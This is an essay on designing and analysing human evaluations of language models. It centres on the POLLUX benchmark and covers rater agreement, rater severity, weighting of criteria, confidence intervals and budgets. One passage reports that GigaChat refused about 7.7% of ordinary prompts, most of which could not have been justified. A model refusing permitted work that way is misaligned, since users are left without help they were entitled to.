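Alpha can be low because of how scores were processed as well as because they are skewed, so a low alpha is not enough reason to replace it with AC1. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored machine-written fact checks on six qualities. Alpha ranged from −0.043 to 0.419, while AC2 ranged from 0.653 to 0.877. AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. On the quality with the lowest alpha, the raters' scores differed by 0.46 points on average. The researchers attribute the low alpha mainly to the narrow range of scores. But they had averaged each rater's scores for three models before calculating agreement, which removed any differences between the models that the raters might have agreed on.

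AC1 can be too high, though. Two raters who read nothing and enter 2 in nine cases out of ten get an AC1 of 0.80, slightly higher than that of the two people who read the rulings.

For a skewed criterion, the most informative figure is therefore how often one rater reports a fault when the other does. In the example, this is zero out of two. Ten rulings are too few for such a count, so the designer needs a sample balanced between faulty and sound responses, like the one for the raters' examination. Alpha and AC1 will then have similar values, and the designer can use either.

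On a scale from 0 to 2, alpha should also account for the size of disagreements. This is usually done by squaring the difference between the scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2. For legal form, this raises alpha from 0.71 to 0.86 because both disagreements were by one point.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) advises researchers to publish a confidence interval with every agreement figure. The intervals are wide for small samples. If two raters agree on 80% of 50 responses, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%, which could mean anything from a rubric that needs rewriting to an excellent one. With 200 responses, it runs from about 74% to 86%.

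James also warns that agreement isn't accuracy. Two lawyers who both overlook a repealed law agree perfectly.

### More raters or more prompts

An estimate of a model's average score on a criterion is uncertain because a different set of prompts or raters would have given a different result. A second rater reduces only the uncertainty due to raters, while an extra prompt reduces the uncertainty due to both prompts and raters.

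Let V(item) be the variance in true quality from one prompt to the next, and V(rater) the variance among raters scoring the same response. With n prompts and k raters for each response:

variance of the average = (V(item) + V(rater)/k) / n

If c(item) is the cost of a prompt and c(rating) the cost of one rating, then:

total cost = n × (c(item) + k × c(rating))

Multiplying the two expressions cancels n, and the best k is the one that makes the product smallest. The product has four terms. Two don't contain k. One of the others, k × V(item) × c(rating), grows as k grows, and the last, V(rater) × c(item) / k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

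k = √( (V(rater) / V(item)) × (c(item) / c(rating)) )

In POLLUX, each prompt took 120 minutes and each rating took 3.1 minutes. If the two variances are equal and each prompt yields a single score, k = √(120/3.1), or about 6 ratings per response. It makes sense to collect several ratings when a prompt takes so much longer than a rating.

However, a POLLUX prompt usually yields far more than one score. Seven models answer it, and raters score each response on about 16 criteria, so the 120 minutes are spread over 112 combinations of response and criterion. That is 1.07 minutes per combination, which gives k = √(1.07/3.1), or 0.59. Each combination needs at least one rater, so the best overlap is one.

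This result doesn't depend much on the assumption of equal variances. An overlap of two is better than one only if the expression under the square root exceeds 2, which at these costs requires V(rater) to be more than 5.8 times V(item). For creativity, one of the criteria on which POLLUX's experts agreed least, the rescaled agreement of 0.29 suggests a ratio of about 2.4.

With equal variances, the time needed to rate 100 prompts with three raters each is enough to rate about 250 prompts with one rater each, which lowers the standard error of each average by about 22%. The advantage of using more prompts is somewhat smaller when models are compared on the same prompts, because a prompt's difficulty affects all the models and largely cancels out. V(item) then includes only how much the difference between two models varies from prompt to prompt.

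Experiments also favor rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated repeated evaluations to see how consistently they ranked the same systems. Rankings were consistently more stable when one rater scored each of n documents than when two raters scored each of n/2 documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of labeled emotional speech and dialogue to test how well a panel's vote could be predicted from a few of its members' votes. The second vote improved the prediction between 32% and 38% as much as the first. In all 15 budgets tested, spreading a fixed number of votes over many items gave better predictions than concentrating them on a few.

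### When a second rater is worth the money

The formula applies only to estimating an average. Some evaluations need a trustworthy score for each response, for example to test a model judge or to decide whether one contract is safe to send, and adding prompts doesn't improve those scores.

If r is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, the reliability of an average of k ratings is:

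kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one rater's grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff considers reliable, while the reliability of the panel's average was 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80 for the average of three raters. If the reliability of a single creativity score in POLLUX is about 0.29, averaging two raters' scores raises it to only 0.45, and ten raters are needed to reach 0.80.

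On yes/no questions, a majority vote corrects many errors with only a few raters. If each rater independently makes a mistake in 10% of cases, the majority of three is wrong in 2.8%. But if a single report decides, adding raters increases false alarms. In POLLUX, Martynov and colleagues had five raters check for critical faults and removed a response's scores if even one rater reported such a fault. If each rater independently reports a nonexistent fault in 1% of cases, one rater would wrongly remove the scores of 1% of sound responses, and five raters would remove those of 4.9%. This rule also catches more real faults, so it suits safety, where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. For unreadable text, which anyone can recognize, a majority vote would be better.

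When two experts score a response and disagree, there is no majority. This happened in 15,300 cases in POLLUX, probably more than a quarter of those that two experts scored. Martynov and colleagues found that leaving these cases out does not change the ranking of the models. They also left out cases without a most common score when they measured the error of their model judges. This is reasonable because there was no agreed score to compare with, but it means that they tested the judges only on responses that people found easier to score.

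A third rater for just those 15,300 cases would have taken about 790 hours and added 3% more ratings, if the panels had had enough people. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, extends this idea by varying the number of raters for each item. The researchers collected 20 or 21 judgements for each item in a test set and used them to simulate different ways of hiring fewer raters. The method they chose adds raters to an item until their answers are consistent enough or the number of raters reaches a limit. Most items need three raters and difficult ones up to 15, for an average of about 6.8.

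A designer who adds raters in this way should calculate agreement from the first two ratings only. Later ratings are collected only for difficult responses, so including them makes agreement look lower than it is.

A second rater is also needed to measure disagreement. If only one person rates each response, the rubric can be very vague without anyone noticing. Having a second rater score a sample is enough to check. If two raters score the same 100 responses and agree on 80%, the 95% interval for their agreement rate is about 72% to 88%, and the extra ratings take around five hours per criterion. The designer can then read the raters' written reasons for the 20 disagreements. Some will be mistakes, some will expose a gap in the rubric, and others will come from raters who want different things, in which case the designer should keep both scores.

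### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters give lower scores than others for the same work, a tendency test researchers call severity. Unlike random error, it doesn't average out as raters score more responses. If a strict lawyer scores every ruling by model X and a lenient one scores every ruling by model Y, Y will have an unfair advantage however many rulings they score.

When two raters score some of the same outputs, the report can estimate how much stricter one is than the other. Suppose lawyer A gives X's rulings an average of 1.5 and lawyer B gives Y's rulings an average of 1.2. Both lawyers also score the same 20 other rulings, on which A averages 1.5 and B averages 1.1. B is therefore stricter by 0.4 points, and adding this to Y's average gives 1.6, which puts Y ahead by 0.1. But the correction is uncertain. If the difference between the two lawyers' scores for the same ruling has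 a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the 0.4 is 0.6/√20, or 0.13. This is larger than Y's lead, so X and Y are too close to rank.

With many raters and criteria, researchers estimate everything at once with the many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician Michael Linacre developed for examinations. It gives the odds that a rater chooses a score rather than the one below it:

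log( P(score) / P(score below) ) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each response has a quality, each criterion a difficulty, each rater a severity, and the step between the two scores a threshold. Suppose a ruling has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are about 4.5 to 1. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, they are about 1.6 to 1.

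Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to an older OpenAI collection of summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient, and three tended to be strict. One of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which narrows the gap between scores for good and bad summaries.

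The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. In the plain averages, a system trained on reference summaries of the same kind of news article ranked above the best system trained on human feedback. These two switched places when the researchers used a related statistical model without rater severity, and the ranking shifted further when they included severity. Rater severity therefore accounts for only part of the change. The new ranking is also less certain because the researchers had to fit the statistical model separately for each system, after a version covering all of them could not produce estimates. There is no independent ranking to check it against.

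Model judges differ in severity too. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, used three model judges. On English conversations, the most lenient scored 0.95 points higher than the strictest after adjusting for differences in the conversations they read. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the strictest judge and one of the models tested. It ranked first under a plain average that used only judges from other developers, which left out its own harsh scores. It came third after a correction for severity and second in the benchmark's final ranking, which used a fuller statistical model. On Chinese conversations, the gap between judges was 0.61, too small to change which model came first.

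Keeping raters from scoring models made by developers they have worked for is a reasonable precaution, but it gives each model a different set of raters. This can bias comparisons between models unless the analysis adjusts for how harshly each rater scores.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per response, but stress that the raters' assignments must also overlap. If lawyers A and B have some rulings in common, and so do B and C, the statistical model can compare A with C through B. If A and B score one batch while C and D score another, nothing connects the two pairs, so the model can't separate strict scoring by the first pair from poor quality in the first batch. Giving every rater responses from all the language models, in random order, reduces the effect of differences between raters even without a statistical correction.

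Connecting raters through a shared set of responses takes much less time than having two raters score everything. Having a second editor score the literacy of all 11,500 POLLUX responses would take 594 hours. If five editors instead scored the same 100 responses and divided the rest, the extra ratings would take about 21 hours. The designer should spread the shared responses over the whole job, because raters' standards can shift during it.

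## Combining the scores into results

After correcting for strict and lenient raters, the designer still has to combine thousands of scores to determine which model to use. This takes several decisions, and in POLLUX some of them change the ranking of the models.

### From ratings to a total

A model's total comes from four successive averages. A response's criterion score is the average of its ratings on one criterion, such as the court ruling's 1.67 for readability, and its response score is the average of its criterion scores. A model's task score is the average of its response scores on one task type, and its total is the average of its task scores. Martynov and colleagues used unweighted averages for the criterion scores.

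The order of averaging affects the result when the groups differ in size. Suppose a model averages 1.8 on 50 poems with 18 criteria each, and 1.2 on 125 physics problems with 8 criteria each. Averaging the two task scores gives 1.50, averaging all 175 responses gives 1.37, and averaging all 1,900 criterion scores gives 1.48. All three are valid, but the first weights tasks equally, the second responses, and the third criterion scores, so the designer has to state which one the ranking uses.

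In POLLUX, the plain average of GPT-4o's task scores is 1.500, but its published total is 1.479, so some task types must count for more than others. The difference of 0.021 is larger than GPT-4o's published lead of 0.015 over GigaChat.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) weights its 100 research tasks equally, although the number of criteria per task ranges from 16 to 77. Pooling the criteria would have given the task with the most criteria nearly five times the weight of the task with the fewest.

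Averages also don't show how the scores are spread. A model that drafts only mediocre rulings, each scoring 1, has the same average as one whose drafts score 2 half the time and 0 the other half. A judge who checks every draft might prefer the second model, but a clerk who sends drafts out unread should avoid it. Reporting the share of 0s next to each average takes almost no extra work and shows this difference.

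### Responses that fail a gate

POLLUX removes a response's scores after a single report of a critical fault. This is sensible for judging the quality of the text, but it means that refusing doesn't lower a model's score. Martynov and colleagues don't make clear whether their published totals leave refusals out. If they do, the effect on the ranking is easy to estimate.

GigaChat ranks fourth with a published total of 1.464. Its average on the refusal criterion is 0.077, so scoring refusals as 0 instead of leaving them out would lower its total to 1.464 × (1 − 0.077), or about 1.35. That would put it about sixth, below YandexGPT (1.391) and T-Pro (1.390). The other models' totals would fall too, but probably by less, since the average for refusals across all models is only 0.02. The estimate of 1.35 may still be too high, because 0.077 is a share of ratings. One report is enough to remove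 a response, so the share of responses removed is at least as large.

The choice of rule therefore favors Sber's own model. This may not be deliberate, but it is a good reason to publish the ranking under both rules.

Scoring every refusal as 0 also penalizes justified refusals, but most of GigaChat's refusals can't have been justified. Its 7.7% refusal rate would mean about 100 refusals on the 1,300 prompts that all seven models answered, and only 30 of the POLLUX prompts were meant to elicit harm.

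How to score refusals depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company choosing a model for its help desk should count an unjustified refusal as 0, because the customer gets nothing, while a researcher studying prose style can leave refusals out. If the designer publishes both the refusal rate and the average quality of the remaining responses, readers can calculate the average with refusals counted as 0.

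Designers can add gates of their own, such as a rule that a ruling scores 0 overall if it cites an invented statute. A rater's mistake on a gate can change the overall score much more than a mistake on an ordinary criterion. If the overall score is the average of 14 criteria and an editor wrongly gives a ruling 0 instead of 2 for literacy, the score drops by 0.14. If a lawyer wrongly reports an invented statute, it drops to 0. Gates should therefore have more raters than ordinary criteria, or at least a second rater should check each response that fails one.

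### Models that answered different prompts

All seven models answered prompts for 26 of the 35 task types, but only three, including GPT-4o, answered prompts for the other nine. Overall scores based on everything each model answered therefore compare models on different sets of tasks. GPT-4o averages 1.436 on the 26 shared types and 1.500 on all 35, so it must have averaged about 1.68 on the other nine.

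Those nine types cover question answering and technical problems. GPT-4o may have been better at them, or they may have been easier to score well on. Some of the science criteria also had a maximum of 3 instead of 2, which inflates an average. The four models without scores on these types could not have gained from any of these effects.

Here are the averages on the 26 shared types, calculated from the published task scores, with each model's rank on usefulness for comparison.

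| Model | Average on the 26 shared types | Rank | Rank on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.542 | 1 | 2 |
| o1 | 1.535 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.436 | 3 | 3 |
| GigaChat | 1.431 | 4 | 4 |
| T-Pro | 1.385 | 5 | 6 |
| YandexGPT | 1.384 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.368 | 7 | 5 |

The gap between GPT-4o and Claude grows from 0.063 in the published totals to 0.106, and GPT-4o's lead over GigaChat shrinks from 0.015 to 0.005. T-Pro and YandexGPT swap places, though a gap of 0.001 is too small to matter. If GigaChat's refusals are spread evenly over the task types and count as 0, its average here falls to about 1.32, which could well put it last.

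Comparing the models only on shared prompts is fair, but it discards 800 of the 2,100 prompts, and the ranking no longer covers factual questions or most technical work. A statistical model can use the extra prompts by estimating how hard each task type is, but it has to assume that a language model's strength carries over from one type to another, which is doubtful for writing poems and writing Python code. It is safer to report two tables, one with all seven models on the 26 shared task types and one with three models on all 35.

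### Equal weights are weights too

An unweighted average still favors some aspects of quality over others, because aspects covered by more criteria count for more. POLLUX rates each response on about 14 criteria besides its two gates, and 11 of the 14 apply to every text. Crowd workers alone rate six of those 11, and only about three of the 14 require knowledge of the field.

An unweighted average can treat a serious error and a minor one as equal. If a court ruling lacks the court's order, its score for legal form falls from 2 to 0, which lowers the average of 14 criteria by 0.14. Two misplaced commas lower the literacy score from 2 to 0 and so lower the average by the same amount, although a lawyer would reject the ruling without an order and send the one with misplaced commas to a proofreader.

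YandexGPT's ranking depends heavily on which criteria are combined. It ranks first on the general criteria, excluding initiative, with an average of 1.780, but last on usefulness, with 1.243. Much of its strength is in literacy, where it averages 1.56 against 0.57 for all responses. With 14 equally weighted criteria, that lead adds about 0.07 to its total. Without it, YandexGPT's total would fall to about 1.31, and it would rank last.

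Absence of repetition has the same weight as literacy but hardly affects the ranking, because the seven models' averages for it are so close that it can change a total by at most 0.003. A designer who wants to know what a total measures should look at how much the models' scores differ on each criterion, as well as at the weights.

Initiative has a different problem, because more of it isn't always better. A ruling that ends by asking whether the parties would like to hear more deserves a lower score, but the POLLUX rubric gives it a higher one. A model that earned one extra point for initiative on every response would gain 0.07 overall, four times the gap between fifth and seventh place. Treating initiative as a task-specific criterion for conversations would prevent this.

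### Asking experts for weights

Experts find it hard to say what percentage of a ruling's quality is legal form, but most find it easier to say whether legal form matters more than clarity, and roughly how much more. The analytic hierarchy process, a method from management research, builds weights from such comparisons. If a lawyer says legal form matters twice as much as correct citations and six times as much as clarity, and citations matter three times as much as clarity, the weights are 6, 3 and 1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. If the lawyer instead says legal form and clarity matter equally but keeps the other two answers, the answers contradict each other, and the designer can ask again.

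Comparing every pair of criteria takes 91 comparisons for 14 criteria and 1,653 for the 58 in POLLUX's tables. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to make the comparisons, then checks its answers for contradictions and revises them. With the resulting weights, the total score identified the preferred of two responses up to 5.79% more accurately than with equal weights, a modest gain. The paper acknowledges that the model may not know enough to judge which criteria are important in fields such as healthcare. Experts could instead compare only the criteria for one task type, or compare whole tiers.

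*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) derives the weights from the scores alone, not from opinions, and gives more weight to criteria that discriminate better between texts. This suits a system that has to sort many texts quickly. It could be disastrous for safety, because a criterion that almost every response passes discriminates very little and would get a low weight just because violations are rare.

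Weights can also be negative, as some of HealthBench's are. In *An Inspectable LLM Council*, each criterion has a positive or negative weight and a score from 0 to 4. An answer that scores 4 on a criterion with weight 10 and 2 on a criterion with weight 5 earns 50 units out of a possible 60. If 30 units are deducted for faults, its final score is 100 × (50 − 30)/60, or 33.3. Deductions apply however good the answer is, but excellent content can still make up for a serious fault if the weights allow it.

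### Four rules, two models

In an invented example, models X and Y draft rulings. On legal form, X leaves out a required part in 25% of its rulings and Y in 10%.

| Criterion | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Clarity | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Absence of repetition | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correct use of the law | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Legal form | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, X wins by 1.56 to 1.52. If a lawyer gives each of the two legal criteria three times the weight of the others, Y wins by 1.51 to 1.36.

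Setting the weights feels arbitrary, so it helps to find the point where the ranking flips. If both legal criteria have weight w and the rest have weight 1, X's weighted sum is 5.6 + 2.2w and Y's is 4.6 + 3.0w. These are equal when w is 1.25. Y ranks higher for any larger w, so the designer doesn't need to settle whether the right weight is 2 or 5.

Under a lexical order, the designer compares the models on the most important criterion first and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Y wins here because more of its rulings are complete, however good X's grammar is. This method is too harsh if applied strictly, since a model with 90.1% complete rulings would beat one with 90.0% that was far better at everything else. Setting a minimum works better in practice. For example, a court might require 95% complete rulings, which would exclude both X and Y, and compare only the models that pass.

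The last option is to publish a profile, meaning the separate scores without a total. A reader can then see that X scores higher on language and Y on legal content. But a table of 58 criteria for seven models has 406 numbers, and a journalist or a manager will average them anyway, with equal weights. A profile is therefore most useful when it is short. Six or seven groups of criteria, such as language, legal content and readers' impressions, are enough for most decisions.

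When choosing one model for one job, the best way to combine scores is to reject anything below set minimums and then compare the rest using expert weights, because people judge real work this way. For a public comparison with no particular use in mind, a short profile of separate scores is more honest than any single total.

If the designer publishes a total, readers should know how much the ranking depends on which measures it includes and how they are weighted. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use software tools on financial tasks, averages nine measures to rank 13 models. When the researchers removed each measure in turn, the ranking stayed the same in five of the nine cases. They also tried giving half the weight to the three measures that a program calculates and half to the six that a model judge scores. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from about 0.79 to 0.826 because it did better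 on the calculated measures. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.974 to the original, which for 13 models is what one swapped pair produces. POLLUX's lower rankings would change under such a test.

### Confidence intervals for prompts and raters

Claude leads o1 by 0.007 on the shared types. A confidence interval shows whether a gap of that size could come from the particular prompts and raters the designer used.

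The bootstrap is the usual way to calculate a confidence interval when the scores pass through several averages. A program draws 1,300 prompts at random from the 1,300 shared ones, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's total and the differences between the totals. It repeats this several thousand times and, for each pair of models, discards the top and bottom 2.5% of the differences. The range of the remaining differences is the 95% interval.

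When prompts are resampled to compute a confidence interval, all of a prompt's scores have to stay together. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) scores recorded conversations on eight qualities and resamples whole conversations, which keeps each conversation's eight scores together. Resampling the scores separately would treat related scores as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

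Prompts that share a source also have to stay together in resampling. *EgoIntent* (2026), which asks people and models what is happening in short video clips, resamples videos rather than clips because its 320 clips come from only 32 videos. With m items per source and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent items. With ten clips per video, or ten questions per contract, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance 1.9 times as large and the confidence interval 38% wider.

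Most published intervals treat the raters as fixed. In *Video2World* (2026), three people compared interactive scenes that AI agents had built from videos, and all three agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of 81 comparisons. The researchers disclose that they resampled the videos but not the raters. Their intervals therefore reflect how the results might vary if the same three people judged other videos, but not how they might vary with other raters.

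To include raters, an analyst can fit a model that splits each score into parts:

score = model + prompt + rater + (model × prompt) + (model × rater) + error

The prompt and rater terms represent prompt difficulty and rater strictness, and they cancel out if every rater scores every model on the same prompts. This design doesn't remove the two combined terms, which are how much better a model does on some prompts than on others and how much a rater likes one model's style. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a simpler version, with a separate effect for each conversation and each rater, to estimate how reliable the average score from about five raters is.

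Invented but plausible figures show why the rater term matters. Suppose the difference between two models' response scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. Over 1,300 prompts, the standard error is 0.4/√1300, or 0.011, and the interval is about ±0.02. Now suppose the same five raters score everything, and the strength of their preference for one model over the other varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.1. That adds a standard error of 0.1/√5, or 0.045, and widens the interval to about ±0.09. Ten times as many prompts would hardly narrow it, and with only five raters the real uncertainty is even larger.

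On the POLLUX averages, an interval of ±0.02 would leave three groups: Claude and o1 at the top, GPT-4o and GigaChat in the middle, and the other three at the bottom. With ±0.09, the middle and bottom groups would merge. POLLUX uses several panels for each response, so one person's taste matters less than in this example, but anyone could calculate the real intervals from the public ratings.

A fair ranking would show these ties. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives each model a range of places instead of a single one, and can separate uncertainty due to the questions from uncertainty due to their wording. With the narrower interval, T-Pro would be "fifth to seventh".

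Comparing every pair among seven models takes 21 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them will show a difference by chance even if all the models are equally good. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about what characters in stories believe, applies the Holm correction to 36 comparisons. With 21 pairs, this correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/21, the next smallest below 0.05/20, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

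Overlapping intervals do not prove that two results are equal. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges* compared the agreement between a model judge's rankings and people's rankings with the agreement among people. The intervals overlapped on seven of eight qualities. But on how well the system handled accents, the human raters' correlation with each other was only 0.08, so matching them was little evidence that the judge was good.

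### What the human baseline can show

The human-written answers to 140 of the POLLUX prompts averaged 1.553, against 1.542 for Claude, the best model. This gap is weak evidence that the human answers were better. If response scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the human average alone is uncertain by about ±0.06, which is five times the gap.

Whether people or Claude lead also depends on which tasks are included. On the 25 task types where both have a score, people average 1.556 and Claude 1.539, but people score higher on only 10. Without the problem-solving tasks, Claude is ahead. In another published table, which covers a different set of tasks, Claude averages 1.569 and scores higher than the human answers. There are fewer than six human answers per task type on average, so a couple of bad ones can change who scores higher on a type. A designer should compare people and models on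 the same prompts, and this baseline has too few prompts to establish who writes better.

The human baseline is more useful as a check on the rubrics. A model that scores 0.9 for literacy makes about as many mistakes as the people, who averaged 0.93. Without the human average, a reader would take 0.9 for a failing grade. The average also implies that a 2 for literacy describes edited text, and the designer has to decide whether that is the right standard for a chat about holiday plans.

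The human answers scored low for formatting but still made the best general impression, so the low scores reflect the criterion more than the quality of the answers. If the total is an equal-weight average of 14 criteria, removing formatting alone would widen the human lead over Claude from 0.01 to between 0.05 and 0.07.

None of these results measures what people in general can do. *MuSeToM* states that its intervals cover the stories it used, with the same three human evaluators, and not a broader population. *EgoIntent* also reports each person's result separately. Overall scores ranged from 69.6 to 71.7, so no individual distorted the human average. Written answers probably vary far more between writers, so a baseline needs several writers per task type, with a separate average for each.

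The raters may also have recognized the human answers, even without labels, because plain paragraphs stand out among responses full of headings and bullet points. If some raters then scored the human answers more generously, that explains part of their lead in general impression. A designer can test this by removing the formatting from a sample of the human and machine answers and having new raters score them.

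## Spending a limited budget on breadth or expertise

More prompts, more raters and better-qualified raters all make an evaluation more trustworthy, but they cost money. A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering many kinds of task and having specialists judge a few thoroughly. Martynov and colleagues published the hours and pay for POLLUX, which show what that choice costs.

### What POLLUX cost

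A rating took 3.1 minutes on average, and one rater needed about 50 minutes to score a response on all its criteria. Several people scored each response, so each response took just over two hours of work. The 467,751 ratings took 24,447 hours. The researchers paid an average of $10.73 an hour, or $262,316 in total, which is about $0.56 per rating and $23 per response.

That figure leaves out some of the work. The researchers collected 489,375 ratings but counted only those they kept, although raters spent time on the others too. Experts also spent two hours writing each of the 2,100 prompts, or two and a half for the longest ones.

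| Work | Hours | Cost at $10.73 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings kept | 24,447 | $262,316 | $2.44 million |
| Ratings deleted | about 1,130 | $12,100 | $0.11 million |
| Writing the prompts | at least 4,200 | $45,100 | $0.42 million |
| Total | about 29,800 | $319,500 | $2.98 million |

The table still omits training and examining the raters, the supervisors' time, and the 16% of prompts that the experts had to revise.

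The last column overstates the cost because it assumes $100 an hour even for spotting repeated paragraphs. Crowd workers gave about 207,000 of the ratings, which took them about 10,700 hours. If they earned $12 an hour and everyone else earned $100, the ratings would cost about $1.5 million instead of $2.4 million. This division of labor would save more than a third, but the evaluation would still be far too expensive for most organizations.

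### What specialists earn

The $100 an hour is an assumption, and published rates are often lower. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) paid dietitians and clinical psychologists a $75 gift card each to judge 25 pairs of responses. Each expert answered three questions per pair and briefly explained each answer, so the pay was $1 per judgement. If a judgement took two minutes, the experts earned $30 an hour. To earn $100 an hour, they would have had to finish in 45 minutes. Lay raters in the same study earned about $12 an hour.

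The freelancers in the *Remote Labor Index* earned roughly $17 an hour, based on their median price and hours. But they did the work rather than judging it, and few were lawyers or doctors. Professionals may also accept a small payment from a university because the research interests them, but expect their normal fee from a company.

Szymanski and colleagues say they compared only two models in two fields because adding more of either would have made the annotation much more expensive, even at $1 per expert judgement. Having the experts rate 15 criteria instead of answering three questions would have multiplied the cost again. These costs are why specialist evaluations tend to cover one or two fields with a few dozen prompts.

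### One budget, three plans

Suppose a designer has $50,000 to compare five models. Crowd workers and ordinary writers earn $12 an hour, and experts earn $100. If each rating takes 3.1 minutes, a crowd rating costs $0.62 and an expert rating costs $5.17. One rater scores each response on each criterion, and a second rater scores a fifth of the responses to check agreement, for an average of 1.2 ratings per response on each criterion.

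**Breadth.** Crowd workers score the six criteria that POLLUX assigned only to crowd workers. This takes 7.2 ratings per response and costs $22.32 for five models' responses to one prompt. Paying a writer to spend two hours on each prompt adds $24. The budget covers 1,050 prompts, or 30 for each of POLLUX's 35 task types.

The depth option uses experts to score all 15 criteria, which costs $465 for the five responses to each prompt. An expert also writes each prompt, which adds $200. The budget covers 75 prompts, or 25 for each of three task types.

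**Mixture.** Crowd workers score responses to 420 prompts, 12 per task type, as in the breadth plan, for about $19,500. The designer then picks ten task types in which a bad response can look fine to a lay reader, such as contracts and medical advice. For these 120 prompts, experts score only four criteria, such as factual accuracy and missing information. Reading time is spread over fewer criteria, so each rating takes perhaps five minutes. Each prompt costs $250, including half an hour for an expert to check it, so the expert work costs $30,000 in total.

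The margins below are 95% intervals for the difference between two models. They are based on the assumption that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, on the scale from 0 to 2, and do not account for differences in the raters' tastes.

| | Breadth | Depth | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task types | 35 | 3 | 35, ten of them with experts |
| Prompts | 1,050 | 75 | 420, of which 120 with experts |
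| Expert hours | 0 | 499 | 300 |
| Margin over all prompts | ±0.02 | ±0.09 | ±0.04 for the crowd, ±0.07 for the experts |
| Margin for one task type | ±0.14 | ±0.16 | ±0.23 |
| Cost | $48,600 | $49,900 | $49,500 |

The breadth plan measures the wrong thing, even though it looks the most precise. The published POLLUX scores show the conclusions it would have led to. Below are each model's average on five of the six crowd criteria (repetition, stray characters, initiative, clarity and formatting) and its rank in the published totals, which count all criteria.

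| Model | Average on five crowd criteria | Rank on crowd criteria | Rank on all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.432 | 1 | 1 |
| T-Pro | 1.413 | 2 | 6 |
| GigaChat | 1.410 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.386 | tied for 4 | 3 |
| o1 | 1.386 | tied for 4 | 2 |
| YandexGPT | 1.373 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.335 | 7 | 7 |

T-Pro rises from sixth place to second, mostly because of its formatting, although it scored lowest of the seven on consistency with real-world facts. The human-written answers, which scored highest overall, would come last at 1.284. Adding naturalness, the sixth criterion, could reorder models that are close together, but it wouldn't measure whether their statements are true. The breadth plan can show which models produce broken or confusing text, and for which tasks, but not which model is best.

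With the depth plan, a law firm can find out which model drafts the best contracts and what is wrong with the others. It learns nothing about the 32 task types that the experts didn't see, and a model's rank on contracts may not hold for poems. If the firm only cares about the three task types that the experts did see, it doesn't need results for the rest. It should still have crowd workers rate formatting and repetition.

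With the mixture, experts rate 120 prompts, compared with 75 under the depth plan, because they no longer rate qualities that non-experts can judge. Its weakness is that twelve prompts per task type are too few to rank models on contracts alone, so the designer has to report results for groups of task types, such as all legal and business writing. The mixture is the best choice for a general comparison, but depth is better for someone with a single use in mind.

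Using crowd scores to choose which models the experts see can save more money, but it can also eliminate strong models. In POLLUX, sending experts only the top three models by crowd criteria would have eliminated o1 and GPT-4o, which ranked second and third on all criteria. Crowd workers should eliminate a model only for faults that make its responses useless, such as frequent unreadable output.

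### How well POLLUX's model judges agreed with its raters

A model judge can score thousands of responses in the time an expert needs for a few. Martynov and colleagues trained two such judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A human-rated training set as large as POLLUX would have taken as much time and labor as POLLUX itself, so they had DeepSeek-R1 score the training responses. As a result, the judges learned to imitate another model instead of the experts.

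The table shows Spearman's correlation between each judge's scores and the raters' scores.

| Judge | All tasks | Only tasks kept out of the judges' training |
|---|---|---|
| POLLUX 7B | 0.668 | 0.619 |
| POLLUX 32B | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.732 | 0.647 |
| GPT-4o | 0.753 | 0.674 |

The paper's discussion correctly notes that even the best general models could not fully replace experts. Its abstract goes too far in describing the trained judges as "effectively replacing costly and less precise human judgments", and the correlations make the judges look like better substitutes for people than they are.

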